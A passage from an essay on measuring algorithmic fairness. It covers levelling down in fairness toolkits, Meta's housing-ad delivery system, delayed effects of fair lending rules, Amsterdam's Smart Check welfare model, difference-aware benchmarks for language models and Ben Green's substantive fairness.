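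A developer can end up in the third row because requiring equal rates does not determine how high the rates should be. Fairness software usually looks for the most accurate model with equal rates. Changing the lowest-confidence predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions, so the software raises the rate in one group and lowers it in the other. Levelling up reduces accuracy more because it requires changing more predictions in the disadvantaged group, including some with fairly high confidence.

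Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on census data about income. They set it to equalise selection rates, then true positive rates, then true negative rates. Each time, it closed the gap partly by worsening the figure for the group that had been doing better. IBM's toolkit did the same in the one example they show. They acknowledge that this does not prove the losses were avoidable. The toolkits' standard reports also make the losses hard to see, because the reports give the difference between groups rather than each group's rate. They cite a worse result from computer vision, where most of the fairness methods in one study reduced the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

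They accept levelling down in some cases. For example, a college that can't afford to spend as much on women's sport as it does on men's could cut the men's budget to reach a fair level. In a cancer test, though, accuracy for one patient does not use up accuracy for another.

### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose that developers set a minimum for each group instead of requiring equality. If M is the chosen rate and t the minimum, the condition is

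M(g) ≥ t for every group g

With a minimum true positive rate of 70%, the second row of the cancer table passes and the original system fails. On the census data, a minimum selection rate raised women's selection rate to match men's without lowering men's. The model was less accurate than under ordinary demographic parity, but it remained at least as accurate for women as for men. The data only record who earns more than a certain amount, so the test shows that the method works but not that it would benefit anyone.

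A minimum rate alone does not prevent levelling down. The documentation for *OxonFair* (2024), a toolkit that lets developers set minimum rates, warns that a model with a minimum true positive rate of 0.6 may lower the rate for groups above that level if this improves accuracy. In the cancer example, a minimum of 70% would allow the rate for white patients to fall from 80% to 70%. OxonFair therefore has a separate setting that forces levelling up.

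The proposal also leaves open which rate should have a minimum. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that levelling up, like equality, could apply to selection rates, true positive rates or people's expected welfare. The choice again depends largely on whether one trusts the labels.

Limited places are a further problem. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses caused by a fairness rule from losses that a shortage makes unavoidable. If an employer has 760 jobs to fill and selects 50 more people from group B, it must select 50 fewer from group A. This is redistribution rather than levelling down because other people get the jobs, but people in group A still lose them.

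### A field test of Meta's advertising system

The best evidence of levelling down in a deployed system comes from online advertising. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department by agreeing to change how it delivers housing adverts. Its new system compares each group's share of an advert's views with that group's share of all advert views among the people the advertiser targets. Meta calls half the sum of the differences "variance". If men and women each account for 50% of all advert views but 40% and 60% of the views of a particular advert, the variance is 10%.

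Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying adverts (*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, 2025). They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, each advert for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and labelled one advert in each pair as a housing advert to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

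The system therefore works by its own measure, but the adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. Imana and colleagues also found levelling down, where both groups saw less of the advert, in four of the six pairs that used an advert for a hair product. Meta's ordinary system showed this advert mostly to Black users and women. The sample is small and covers only one product, and the two adverts in each pair went to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the difference.

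Part of the problem is that the settlement's metric is based on views, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by sex. The metric also gives small and large campaigns equal weight. In a sample of political adverts on Meta, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views, so a platform could meet a target of 81% of adverts while leaving most views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues recommend counting how many people in each group an advert reaches.

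The loss of reach seems avoidable. Imana and colleagues tried splitting the advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation in which stronger competition for women's attention made parity expensive. The platform's best response was to show men fewer adverts for important opportunities and women no more than before, but requiring it to keep the total number of views constant prevented this.

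### The value of what people receive

An approval count does not show the size of each loan or whether it helped or harmed the borrower. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) discusses a lending model that developers had adjusted to approve more Black applicants. The false positive rate rose by 362%, and the average loan to Black applicants fell by 36%. The paper suggests that more than half of the Black applicants might have ended up in debt, although the original study did not report this figure. It concludes that an auditor should measure the net effect on the group, including the harm from loans that people cannot repay.

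A fairness rule can also change how much a firm invests in its model. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites a theoretical result from 2022 in which a parity rule leaves every group worse off because firms have less reason to invest in accuracy. Hardt and colleagues expected a different rule, equal true positive rates, to give firms more reason to do so. The two claims are compatible because they concern different rules. Both are predictions about firms' behaviour, which an auditor could check by tracking each group's error rates over several years.

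### When equal lending lowers credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what happens to a group after a bank applies a fairness rule. In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if they repay and falls by 150 if they default. For someone who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

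This is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it gains from a repayment breaks even at a repayment probability of 80%, so it needs a higher probability than the borrower does.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, a bank lends first to those most likely to repay. The scores of the people it refuses stay the same.

| Added borrowers | Share of the group with a loan | Expected change for each added borrower | Change in the group's average score |
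|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with a 90% chance of repaying | 20% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 150 with a 75% chance | 35% | +18.75 | +13.3 |
| 250 with a 40% chance | 60% | −60 | −1.7 |

A bank that seeks only profit lends to 20% of the group. If demographic parity requires it to lend to 35%, the group's average score rises more than it would at 20%. If parity requires 60%, the average score falls. Liu and colleagues call this fall "active harm". They use "relative harm" for cases where the group does worse than it would under the profit-seeking bank, even if its average score still rises.

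"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tested its model on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used, restricted to Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Requiring equal true positive rates did not, and it changed their scores by about the same amount as maximizing profit. When a default cost ten times as much as a repayment earned, none of the rules lowered the average score of Black borrowers. The bank then lends to fewer white borrowers too, so it can match their approval rate without making as many risky loans to Black borrowers.

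Liu and colleagues proved that requiring equal true positive rates can also cause harm, and that it sometimes makes a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. They also found that fairness rules are less likely to cause harm if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because it then starts out lending too little. They suggest that the bank instead aim directly for the largest rise in the group's average score, within a limit on lost profit. In the table, this would mean lending to 35% of the group if the lost profit stays within that limit.

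### Later work on delayed effects

Much depends on what happens to people the bank refuses. Liu and colleagues assumed that being refused does not change an applicant's credit score. *FairSense* (2025), which describes a tool for simulating such systems, notes that rejected applicants may apply elsewhere and that repeated credit checks can lower their scores.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) includes this effect. In its main simulations, a refused applicant loses 50 points. With Liu and colleagues' figures for repayment and default, a loan is then better than a refusal for anyone whose chance of repaying is above 44%, compared with 67% if a refusal has no effect. Someone with a 50% chance loses 37.5 points on average with the loan and 50 without it, so lending to her reduces the loss but still leaves her worse off on average than before she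 applied.

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants from the same credit data to test whether a fairer lending rule could turn out better for both sides. They compared rules that give different weights to fairness and to the lender's losses. When fairness meant reducing the rejection rate of the worse-off group, very small weights on fairness were a poor choice, because some fairer rule was at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group after the scores had changed, and better for one of them. With a reward of 75 points for repayment, this was true of every weight below about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fairer rule at that weight lowered the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and left the threshold for white applicants unchanged.

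When fairness meant an equal rejection rate, however, the lender also raised the threshold for white applicants, who were 88% of the total, and its losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. In this model, the lender can therefore recover the cost of levelling up, but it loses money by levelling down.

The study also shows that a lender's accuracy can improve because its borrowers are doing worse. In one simulation, scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the lender accepted more Black applicants, more of them defaulted and their chances of repaying later declined. The lender's predictions became more accurate because some applicants it refused would once have repaid but now would not, so a deployer that tracks only accuracy would count this as success.

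All these findings come from models and simulations because, according to *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), ordinary credit records come from a single lending rule, and testing a rule likely to harm a protected group would be unethical and conflict with fair-lending regulations. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that estimate delayed effects from later data and use the estimates to adjust the model. More simply, and without adopting a harmful rule, a lender could wait a year and then compare applicants who were just above its threshold with those who were just below it. The lender would need credit records for the people it refused, and the comparison would provide little information about people far from the threshold.

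### Whether the system demeans or stereotypes people

Recognition concerns how a system portrays and treats people, which it can do badly even if it selects every group at the same rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite *Cazares v. Barber*, a 1990 US case in which a school had kept a student out of the National Honor Society because of her pregnancy, marital status and living situation. She won, and the school district then cancelled the ceremony and left the programme. This treated the students equally, but in the researchers' view it harmed her self-image and her standing with others.

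A model can describe groups of people differently without doing them an injustice. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) applies the work of Nancy Fraser, who argues that a claim of misrecognition succeeds only if a social norm keeps people from taking part in society as equals. By this test, a model that calls women "warm" and men "decisive" in job references raises a concern if employers treat warmth as a sign that someone cannot manage. An auditor therefore has to know how readers use the text.

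| Question | Quantity | Data needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do generated evaluations rely on stereotypes? | Differences in praise, criticism and described traits when only the name changes | Many paired outputs from the deployer's own prompts, and raters who cannot see the names | Stereotypes that affect both versions equally |
| Does the model judge individuals by group averages? | Error for each group among people who in fact do equally well | Scores, group membership and later results | People whose results nobody records |
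| Do errors or checks humiliate people? | Share of blameless people in each group whom the system flags, and what happens to them | Results of checks, procedures, complaints and interviews | People too embarrassed to complain or to apply |

The average tone of generated evaluations can be misleading. In the CV summaries that Nghiem and co-authors studied, changing the name mainly affected the most extreme praise and criticism. Suppose a model adds a harsh remark to 3% of one group's summaries and unusual praise to another 3% of them. The group's average tone may not change, but 30 in every 1,000 of its members now have a summary that could end their application. An auditor should therefore compare how often each group receives the harshest summaries, as well as the averages.

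It is doubtful that a standard stereotype test predicts what a model does in use. The hiring audits described earlier give only indirect evidence, because they measured decisions rather than descriptions. Karvonen and Marks found gaps with realistic prompts that simple prompts did not reveal, and Vohra and Ravikiran found that models usually recognise an openly comparative test. A stereotype test that asks a model directly about women or Black people is both simple and easy to recognise, so a deployer learns more from the outputs its staff actually read.

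### Group averages and humiliating checks

A model can stereotype people and be accurate. Suppose an employer predicts performance from a test score T and the average performance m of the applicant's group:

prediction = 0.7T + 0.3m

If the averages are 70 in group A and 60 in group B, two applicants who both score 80 on the test get predictions of 77 and 74. When the test is unreliable, using the group average can reduce the total error, which would improve the model's result in an audit of accuracy. But if the test is right on average, the model will underestimate the people who go on to perform at 80 by 3 points in A and by 6 in B. It marks strong applicants from B down further because of other people's results in their group, much as Ofqual's algorithm marked down strong students in weak schools.

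*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) reports that, in lending data, Black borrowers were less likely to repay than white borrowers with similar credit scores, possibly because of social conditions that the score does not capture. A lender that added race to its model might predict repayment better, but it would also rate a Black borrower who always repays below a white borrower with the same score. For Fredman this would be a clear failure of recognition, though someone concerned only with accuracy could accept it. It could also reduce the number of Black borrowers who get loans.

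Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment when a system chooses people for checks. Suppose a welfare office has 10,000 claimants in each of two groups and investigates 200 from each. It finds problems with 120 claims from the first group and 40 from the second, so it has investigated 80 blameless people in the first group and 160 in the second. The office could report the share of investigated people who are blameless (40% and 80%) or the share of blameless people whom it investigates (about 1% and 2%). Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these measures to the share of prisoners who are innocent and the share of innocent people who are in prison. The second measure gives much smaller figures and can make the same harm look minor, so the office should report both.

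Neither figure measures what the check is like. A letter asking for a payslip is less humiliating than an investigator questioning the neighbours. Interviews with the people affected are probably the best source on this, though those who gave up their claims to avoid a check will be hard to find. Which errors cause harm also depends on how a system is used. A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest when police use facial recognition to search a crowd, while a missed match can get an innocent person into trouble when a government uses it to check that migrants are following the terms of their visas.

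### When raising selection creates stigma

Redressing disadvantage can conflict with reducing stereotyping. In the hiring example, an employer might lower the threshold for group B until it selects 450 people from each group. Since only 300 people in B have the "qualified" label, at most 67% of those selected from B are qualified, compared with 89% in A. Colleagues who know about the lower threshold may then doubt everyone hired from B, including the 300 who didn't need it. If the labels are accurate, these doubts have some basis on average but are unfair to those 300. If biased managers produced the labels, the doubts are themselves a stereotype.

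An employer can measure this effect by having reviewers grade work samples without names and comparing the grades with managers' ratings. If the ratings of people from B fall after the programme starts while the anonymous grades stay the same, the programme has probably damaged their reputation. The employer would also need to ask the people it hired whether they are being left out of important projects, because this may not show up in ratings.

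This is more a reason to choose the method carefully than to give up on raising selection rates. Under Fraser's test, a remedy is acceptable only if it does not keep people from participating as equals. Removing the penalty for career breaks for all applicants would raise women's selection rate without marking anyone as a special case, just as free school meals carry less stigma when other pupils cannot tell who receives them. But a change that applies to everyone also helps people who were not disadvantaged, so it may move fewer jobs to the disadvantaged group than a targeted change would.

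Mistakes that help people in one setting can stigmatise them in another. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend accepting more false positives for disadvantaged groups and paying for the follow-up. A false positive in cancer screening usually means an extra scan, but in welfare fraud detection it means an honest person has to prove her innocence.

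## Measuring participation and structural change in a deployed model

An employer or a city can usually learn from its own files whom it selected and how they fared, but it has fewer records on Fredman's other two dimensions, participation and transformation. Participation concerns whether the people affected by a system help shape it and can contest its results. Transformation concerns whether an institution adapts to people it used to exclude or expects them to conform. The measures below are again inferred from Fredman's text.

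For participation, a deployer can count some things, but each count needs interpreting.

| Question | What a deployer can count | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Who had power over the system? | Who chose the fairness metric, when affected people first saw the plan, and whether anyone could refuse it | Whether they knew enough to object, and whether they spoke for others |
| Did consultation change anything? | Objections that led to a change before launch | Whether the changes met the main objection |
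| Can people contest decisions? | Appeals and reversals in each group | Whether people who do not appeal are content |
| Do people stay away? | Eligible people in each group who never apply | Whether the system is the reason |

The number of meetings is a poor measure, because a deployer can hold many and change nothing.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Caseworkers had been making this choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more faulty applications among them. It also wanted to avoid a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents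 of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

Amsterdam gave journalists the model and ran their tests on the city's confidential records. Two accounts resulted: Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story written with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

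Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the government's Algorithm Register, one employee would then check the flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

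Lighthouse Reports calculated several metrics for the original model. A positive prediction harms the applicant here, and "wrongly flagged" means that the model flagged an application that did not need investigating.

| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of all applicants) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
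| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, out of those flagged) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last metric. City officials rejected that metric because they thought it measured efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. They chose to equalise the false positive share instead, so that each group would bear an equal burden of needless investigations.

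That choice has a consequence that is easy to miss. If p is the share of a group whose applications do need investigating, then

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − p)

The figures in the table imply that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 13.70%, the false positive rate would still have been about 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. An honest non-Dutch applicant would have been more likely to be investigated than an honest Dutch one, even though the metric was meant to spread that risk evenly. Welfare recipients might have preferred to equalise the false positive rate, which is one reason to record who chose the metric.

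### Reweighting and the pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

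To correct the bias by nationality, the developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose 500 of 1,000 Western cases and 600 of 1,000 non-Western cases have the label "investigation worthy". Weights of 1.1 for the 500 and 0.917 for the 600 make each group count as 550 cases with the label. Weights of 0.9 and 1.125 for the remaining cases make each group count as 450 without it. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so characteristics that stand in for nationality are less useful for predicting the label.

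Reweighting almost equalised the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as expected from the impossibility results. So did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, and the city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still treat particular combinations of groups unfairly, such as women with a migration background.

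In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of one uncovering a problem barely changed. It suspects the threshold was too low, since more than half of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations, but a low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction.

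Chance may explain part of the gap between women and men. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be a gap of 3.3 percentage points, which is less than two standard errors. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the bias analysis as inconclusive, consistent with this calculation. It also reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts the journalists. Their account is easier to check because they published their data and code. But they say the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so neither side could compare the two methods well on the same applications.

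In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated, and caseworkers took over screening again. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### What the welfare recipients could change

Since late 2021, Amsterdam had consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It considered some variables, such as year of birth, discriminatory and objected to the lack of democratic control. It also thought that searching so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, a pilot of 1,600 applications would include about 48 fraudulent ones, although the city was also looking for honest mistakes.

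In response, the developers removed age and used fewer variables, but they did not accept the main objection, and the pilot went ahead about a year later. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month set for its launch, and did not vote on it. Amsterdam would therefore score fairly well on an audit that counted changes made after consultation, but not on one that checked whether the people affected could refuse the system. openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with ultimately ending the project. The dates suggest participation had a smaller role, since the city overruled the recipients in 2022 and stopped after the pilot produced worrying figures.

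This does not mean that recipients should have had a veto. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved the system, and a group that distrusts all checks might reject even one that would spare many of its members an investigation. Fredman's test is whether others hear people's views and take them seriously. A deployer could meet it without giving them a veto by publishing each objection with a reasoned answer before launch, including the objection that the system should not exist.

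The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly, according to its official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A year later it set up a successor under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The new council has six to twelve members, appointed by the city's executive, and can give advice without being asked. The executive must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time, normally within six weeks, but may reject it. The city must also provide staff support and explain policy questions, which should help members deal with technical proposals. Members of the old council cannot join. The stated reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who gained experience from Smart Check.

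### Appeals, complaints and people who stay away

Contesting a decision is a more individual form of participation. A high number of appeals from one group can be an early warning of discrimination. In 2023 journalists reported that more than 95% of students who appealed against decisions by the Dutch student finance agency had a migration background. A later study of how the agency checked student grants, Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*, supported the suspicion of indirect discrimination.

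A low reversal rate is harder to interpret. Suppose an office rejects 500 claims from each of two groups. The first group files 100 appeals and wins 30, while the second files 25 and wins 15. The office has then reversed 6% of its rejections in the first group and 3% in the second. The lower rate could mean that the office made fewer mistakes about the second group, or that many wrong rejections in that group still stand. The second group won 60% of its appeals, compared with 30% for the first, so perhaps only its members with very strong cases appealed. The office can find out by having someone review a random sample of the rejections that nobody appealed.

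Many offices could not calculate these rates because they do not record group membership. Amsterdam officials count 301 complaints about how welfare staff treated people from 2021 to 2023 in a draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*. They had not sorted these complaints any further, and only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in the recorded subject. The department does not ask about origin or religion, to prevent bias. This protects applicants from prejudiced caseworkers, but it means the city cannot see whether one group complains more than another.

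Appeals may also do little to make people accept AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition to it.

People who never apply do not appear in a model's records, so to measure non-use, a deployer must estimate how many people in each group are eligible and compare that with the number who claim. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied. The city has a related tool for other kinds of support. The Algorithm Register's *DIAfragma* describes a system, in use since 2022, that combines data on low-income households for a department that wants everyone eligible for its assistance schemes to use them.

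### Whether the institution changes its criteria

To measure transformation, a deployer first has to find out which criteria produce a disparity. This is easiest when a model adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic. If fⱼ is the contribution of characteristic j to the score, the gap in average scores between groups A and B is

Σⱼ [average of fⱼ in A − average of fⱼ in B]

The largest terms show which criteria to examine, but not whether those criteria are justified. That depends on whether each criterion predicts how well someone can do the job or only how well they fit its present arrangements.

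A deployer should also record what it did about the criterion. In the earlier career-break example, the employer rejects everyone with a long break (5% of men and 30% of women) and selects half of the rest. It could close the resulting gap in two ways.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women with a long break selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 47.5% | 35% | 0% |
| Lower threshold for women without a long break | 47.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
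| No career-break rule | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The lower threshold reaches demographic parity by selecting 68% of the women without a long break, and Fredman objects to this kind of parity. A deployer can detect it by comparing selection rates within the disadvantaged group between people who fit the old norm and people who don't.

A narrowing gap can be similarly misleading. Suppose 1,000 women apply in the first year under the original rule, including 300 with long breaks, and the employer selects 350. The next year, 200 of the women with breaks decide not to apply. The employer again selects 350 women, now out of 800, so their selection rate rises to 43.75%. The gap with men falls from 12.5 points to 3.75, although the employer has changed nothing and fewer women applied. An auditor should therefore track applications alongside selection rates.

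Disabled applicants may ask for accommodations, such as extra time on a recruitment test. A deployer can record how many people in each group ask, how many receive what they asked for and how long they wait. A high approval rate is a good sign if people feel free to ask. Fewer requests can also be a good sign. If the employer drops the time limit because speed does not matter in the job, requests for extra time will fall to zero and disabled applicants will be better off. Fredman would often prefer this kind of change, because nobody has to ask for an exception.

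### Testing whether models recognise relevant differences

A model that treats everyone identically may fail to accommodate anyone. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. It also introduced eight tests, four about facts and four about values, in which the right answer sometimes depends on the group.

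| Test | Type | Example of a difference the model should recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Fact | Which of two countries has a higher percentage of Christians |
| Occupation | Fact | Which racial group is overrepresented in an occupation |
| Law | Fact | A synagogue may consider religion when it hires an executive director |
| Asylum | Fact | Which religious group has a stronger claim of persecution in a given country |
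| Assumptions | Value | It is more harmful to assume that a man in a wheelchair did not understand a discussion than to assume it of a man with a briefcase |
| Statements | Value | The same demeaning joke is more harmful about Africans than about Europeans |
| Affirmative action | Value | Whether an occupation should try harder to recruit Black Americans |
| Cultural appropriation | Value | Who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party |

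Each test has 1,000 questions where the groups differ in a relevant way and 1,000 where they do not. Let A be the number of questions of the first kind that the model answers correctly, and F the number of questions of the second kind where it wrongly picks out a group. The two scores are

DiffAware = A / 1,000

CtxtAware = A / (A + F)

DiffAware measures how often the model recognises a real difference between groups. CtxtAware measures how often the model is right to draw a distinction when it draws one, excluding cases where the groups do differ but it picks the wrong one. A model that correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and claims a difference in 250 questions where they don't, scores 0.60 on DiffAware and 0.71 on CtxtAware. A model that always says the groups are the same would score zero on DiffAware, even though it would score perfectly on most existing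 benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new tests, where guessing gives 0.33. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. The researchers then used four prompts from earlier research to instruct three of the larger models to avoid bias. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, most sharply on the questions about values. Some factual answers also became wrong. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that they were not. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, because the models also began to report differences where there were none.

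The legal test is the closest to Fredman's fourth dimension. One question describes a clothing store that bans headwear, and the model has to recognise that US law may require an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. An employer that tells its screening model to ignore religion, as many would, could make the model worse at spotting such cases. But the test is multiple-choice, and all its legal questions are rewordings of 66 scenarios, so a good score would not prove that a model handles real requests well. The tested models are also two years old.

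The tests on values are less useful as a general standard, because a defender of merit could fully understand the question about affirmative action and still reject the answer marked correct. The researchers accept that users may hold other values, and advise choosing the tests that suit a given use instead of averaging all eight.

### Green's case for looking beyond the decision

Even a model that recognises every relevant difference makes its decisions inside an institution with fixed rules and penalties. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Ben Green argues that researchers create much of their own difficulty by taking those rules and penalties as given. He calls the usual approach formal algorithmic fairness because it judges only the inputs and outputs of a single decision. Under this approach, the impossibility results seem to leave reformers with a choice between flawed metrics.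 His alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, starts from two conditions that make the conflict between metrics so damaging: an oppressed group more often has the attribute that counts against people, and the institution punishes people who have it.

Reformers can reduce the difference between the groups before the decision, which Green calls the relational response, or reduce the harm that follows the decision, which Green calls the structural response. These responses should come before the question of whether an algorithm would help.

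Green's main example is the decision to detain a defendant before trial. The first step is to diagnose the inequality. He attributes the higher recorded reoffending rate of Black defendants in the US largely to past and present discrimination, and says that biased arrest records do not fully explain it. Even a perfectly accurate risk tool would therefore send a larger share of Black defendants to jail. Detention then worsens the inequality by raising a defendant's chance of conviction and lowering later employment.

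The second step is to look for reforms. Better access to education, welfare and housing can reduce crime, and lawmakers can decriminalise behaviour that earlier laws criminalised to control minorities. Courts can also detain fewer people. Green cites programmes that support high-risk defendants, and several jurisdictions that saw no increase in reoffending after they stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies.

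To see what each response would do, suppose a perfect tool assesses 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants who reoffend at the rates in Chouldechova's Florida data, 51% and 39% respectively.

| Policy | Black defendants detained | White defendants detained | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain everyone flagged | 510 | 390 | 120 | 1.31 |
| Structural: detain one in five of those flagged and support the rest | 102 | 78 | 24 | 1.31 |
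| Relational: reduce the Black reoffending rate to 42% | 420 | 390 | 30 | 1.08 |
| Both | 84 | 78 | 6 | 1.08 |

The structural response keeps 408 Black defendants out of jail but leaves the ratio between the groups unchanged, so an auditor who looked only at the ratio would report no progress.

The third step is to consider how algorithms could benefit people. Several states use them to clear criminal records faster, and courts could use risk scores to direct help to people. Similarly, if a high Smart Check score led to a phone call offering help with the form, a false positive would take a few minutes of an applicant's time, and it would matter much less which group received more false positives.

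"Escape" is a strong word for this. An imperfect tool would still face the conflict between metrics in every row of the table, because the reoffending rates never become equal. Green accepts that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness at once when it judges individuals in an unequal society, but his reforms change how much harm the conflict does.

### What a deployer can control

A deployer can reply that it seldom controls these conditions. For example, an employer cannot fix the schools its applicants attended, nor can a court build housing. Amsterdam's spokesperson told the journalists that national law obliges cities to punish welfare recipients and leaves cities little room to set their own policy. Someone still has to decide which applications to check, and any method will have different error rates for different groups. Stopping Smart Check did not avoid this problem, because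 the caseworkers who took over again had their own biases. The city promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times, according to Pulitzer Center.

Green anticipates part of this reply. He does not expect every reform to be possible at once, and suggests that reformers list the changes they want, keep those likely to work, then pick those that could win enough support. He also accepts ordinary fairness metrics where the disparity does not reflect social hierarchy and the decision does not make it worse. But in the hard cases, where hierarchy is present and the deployer must still decide, his framework gives little guidance on which error rates to equalise while the larger reforms are under way.

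Deployers therefore do need a metric, as the reply argues, but they are still responsible for changing what they control. A city under strict national rules can still choose how many people to investigate, whether to telephone before visiting, and how to treat an honest mistake. In its draft letter, Gemeente Amsterdam planned to reduce fines further, distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and error, and shorten the repayment period for unintentional welfare debts.

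## Whether equal outcomes conflict with merit

People who object to equal selection rates often say that an employer can reach them only by hiring worse candidates. "Worse" could refer to merit itself, meaning how well a person would do the job, to the label that stands for merit in the data, or to the model's prediction of that label. Studies of the "cost of fairness" usually measure accuracy as how often predictions match labels. A rule that lowers this accuracy may reduce merit only slightly or not at all.

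Critics of merit also object to different things. Hepple's objection to unchallenged standards of merit is about what an employer ought to count as merit. The Indian judges in *Nitisha* were more concerned with the criteria and records that the army used to measure it. But once an employer has fixed the duties of a job, some people would do it better than others, and a label can identify them correctly or incorrectly.

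### Equal selection with 760 places

The screener in the earlier hiring example selected 450 people from group A and 310 from group B. Suppose the firm has 760 jobs and decides to take 380 people from each group of 1,000. It raises the threshold for A and lowers it for B, so 70 borderline applicants from A lose their places to 70 from B. Assume 45 of the 70 from A have the "qualified" label, compared with 30 of the 70 from B.

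| | Original selection | Equal selection |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, labelled qualified | 400 | 355 |
| Group A, others | 50 | 25 |
| Group B, labelled qualified | 240 | 270 |
| Group B, others | 70 | 110 |
| Labelled qualified in total | 640 | 625 |

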